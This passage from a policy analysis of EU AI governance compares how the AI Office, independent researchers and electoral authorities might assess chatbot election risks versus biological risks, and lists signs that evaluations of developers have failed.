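The AI Office looks like a strong candidate to assess the risk of manipulation because it can demand data from every developer, and the Commission also supervises the largest platforms. But governments and the Commission are subjects of political debate, and governments want to win elections. If several chatbots criticised the Commission's migration policy, officials might be tempted to treat this as manipulation, and even an honest decision could look like censorship. This conflict of interest is less of a problem in assessing the risk of biological attacks, which governments want to prevent as much as anyone does.

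Independent researchers should therefore produce most of the evidence. The Commission could hire a consortium and obtain the data, but the contract would have to guarantee the consortium's right to publish its findings without political approval. The AI Office's existing tender covers harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks, so contractors may already be able to do some of this work.

The choice of what to examine should also be more public than in the biological case. The AI Office could publish a list of proposed risks and invite comments from political parties, electoral authorities and civil society before the researchers settled on the final questions. Electoral authorities could set limits on clear errors, such as at most one wrong answer in a thousand about when or how to vote. There is no comparable limit on political persuasion that most people would accept, so researchers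 could measure it and publish the results without passing or failing the model.

A second research team should check the findings using the same data. No single authority would then have to decide what happens to all the models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends dividing responsibilities according to who controls a system, has the information and can respond. If all ten chatbots had copied the wrong date from an official website, the electoral authority could correct the website, and developers could check that their chatbots now gave the correct date. Platforms could remove fake accounts. Withdrawing one model would achieve much less, because its users could switch to another chatbot with the same error.

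The work should start at least four months before the election campaign, because ten companies might need 12 weeks to supply usage data in a common format, and researchers another three to analyse it. The eight-week comparison allows three weeks to agree on questions, two to run them and three to analyse the answers. During the campaign, researchers could repeat the most important questions every week and report serious errors within a day. A full study of the effects on voters might take six months after the vote.

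The *Code of Practice* lets a developer make evaluators with special access wait up to 30 business days before publishing their findings, and longer in exceptional cases. Thirty business days is six weeks, as long as many election campaigns, so a developer could hold back findings throughout a campaign. The contract should let evaluators report simple errors about voting publicly without any delay.

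### Why the best arrangement differs

The present law fits neither case perfectly. It lists biological weapons as a risk, but the AI Office might finish its review too late. The combined effect on elections may fall outside the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, so the Commission might have to rely partly on the Digital Services Act.

For biological risks, one public authority needs the power to stop a release quickly, even if that sometimes delays a safe model. Giving one authority similar power over political information would itself be dangerous. Several bodies with limited powers coordinate more slowly, but no single body can block a chatbot for producing political criticism.

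Repeating an assessment is also riskier for some subjects than for others. Each additional team that assesses biological weapons risks makes a leak more likely. Most of the questions and answers in an assessment of election risks can be public, so a second team adds little danger and may discover that the first was biased.

These conclusions depend on some of the assumptions. If the AI Office recruited biologists with security clearance, it could do much more of the biological assessment itself. If the Commission refused to let contractors publish freely, a donor-funded research group might be a better choice to assess risks to elections, even though it would have less access to data.

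### Detecting a failure

An arrangement that looks good in law can still produce poor assessments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter which warns that the most demanding duties currently rest on developers' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

 

An approval should also state how much officials examined themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, proposes several levels of assurance for third-party audits.

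A long series of favourable reports deserves some suspicion. Suppose one model in five has a serious problem. The chance that none of ten models has one is about 11 per cent, and for 20 models about 1 per cent. An evaluator with 20 clean reports has therefore probably missed a problem or kept quiet about it, unless serious problems are much rarer than assumed. The AI Office could test the evaluator by giving it a model with a known flaw, without revealing which model it is.

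Withheld results are harder to detect because outsiders don't know what to look for. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that developers register certain safety tests in advance. The AI Office could then compare the list with the final report and ask about any missing tests. Employees may also know about unreported results, and the chairs who drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* recommend a dedicated channel for reporting concerns anonymously. Outside researchers are a less reliable source. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that those who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

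None of the signs below proves a failure, so the last column gives an innocent explanation to rule out.

| Failure | Observable sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Public approval without fresh testing | The decision cites only the developer's results, and the AI Office has no test records of its own | Officials recently tested an almost identical model |
| Assessments finished after release | The final report is dated after the release, or the evaluators tested an earlier version than the one on sale | The developer released an urgent safety fix |
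| Evaluators who never report bad news | Many favourable reports in a row, and no model changes after an evaluation | Serious problems are rare |
| Repeated work by several bodies | Developers answer the same questions several times, and nobody compares the answers | A second team is deliberately checking a doubtful result |
| Developers withholding results | Registered tests are missing from the report, evaluators say that redactions affect their conclusions, or critics lose access | The developer abandoned a faulty test and explained why |
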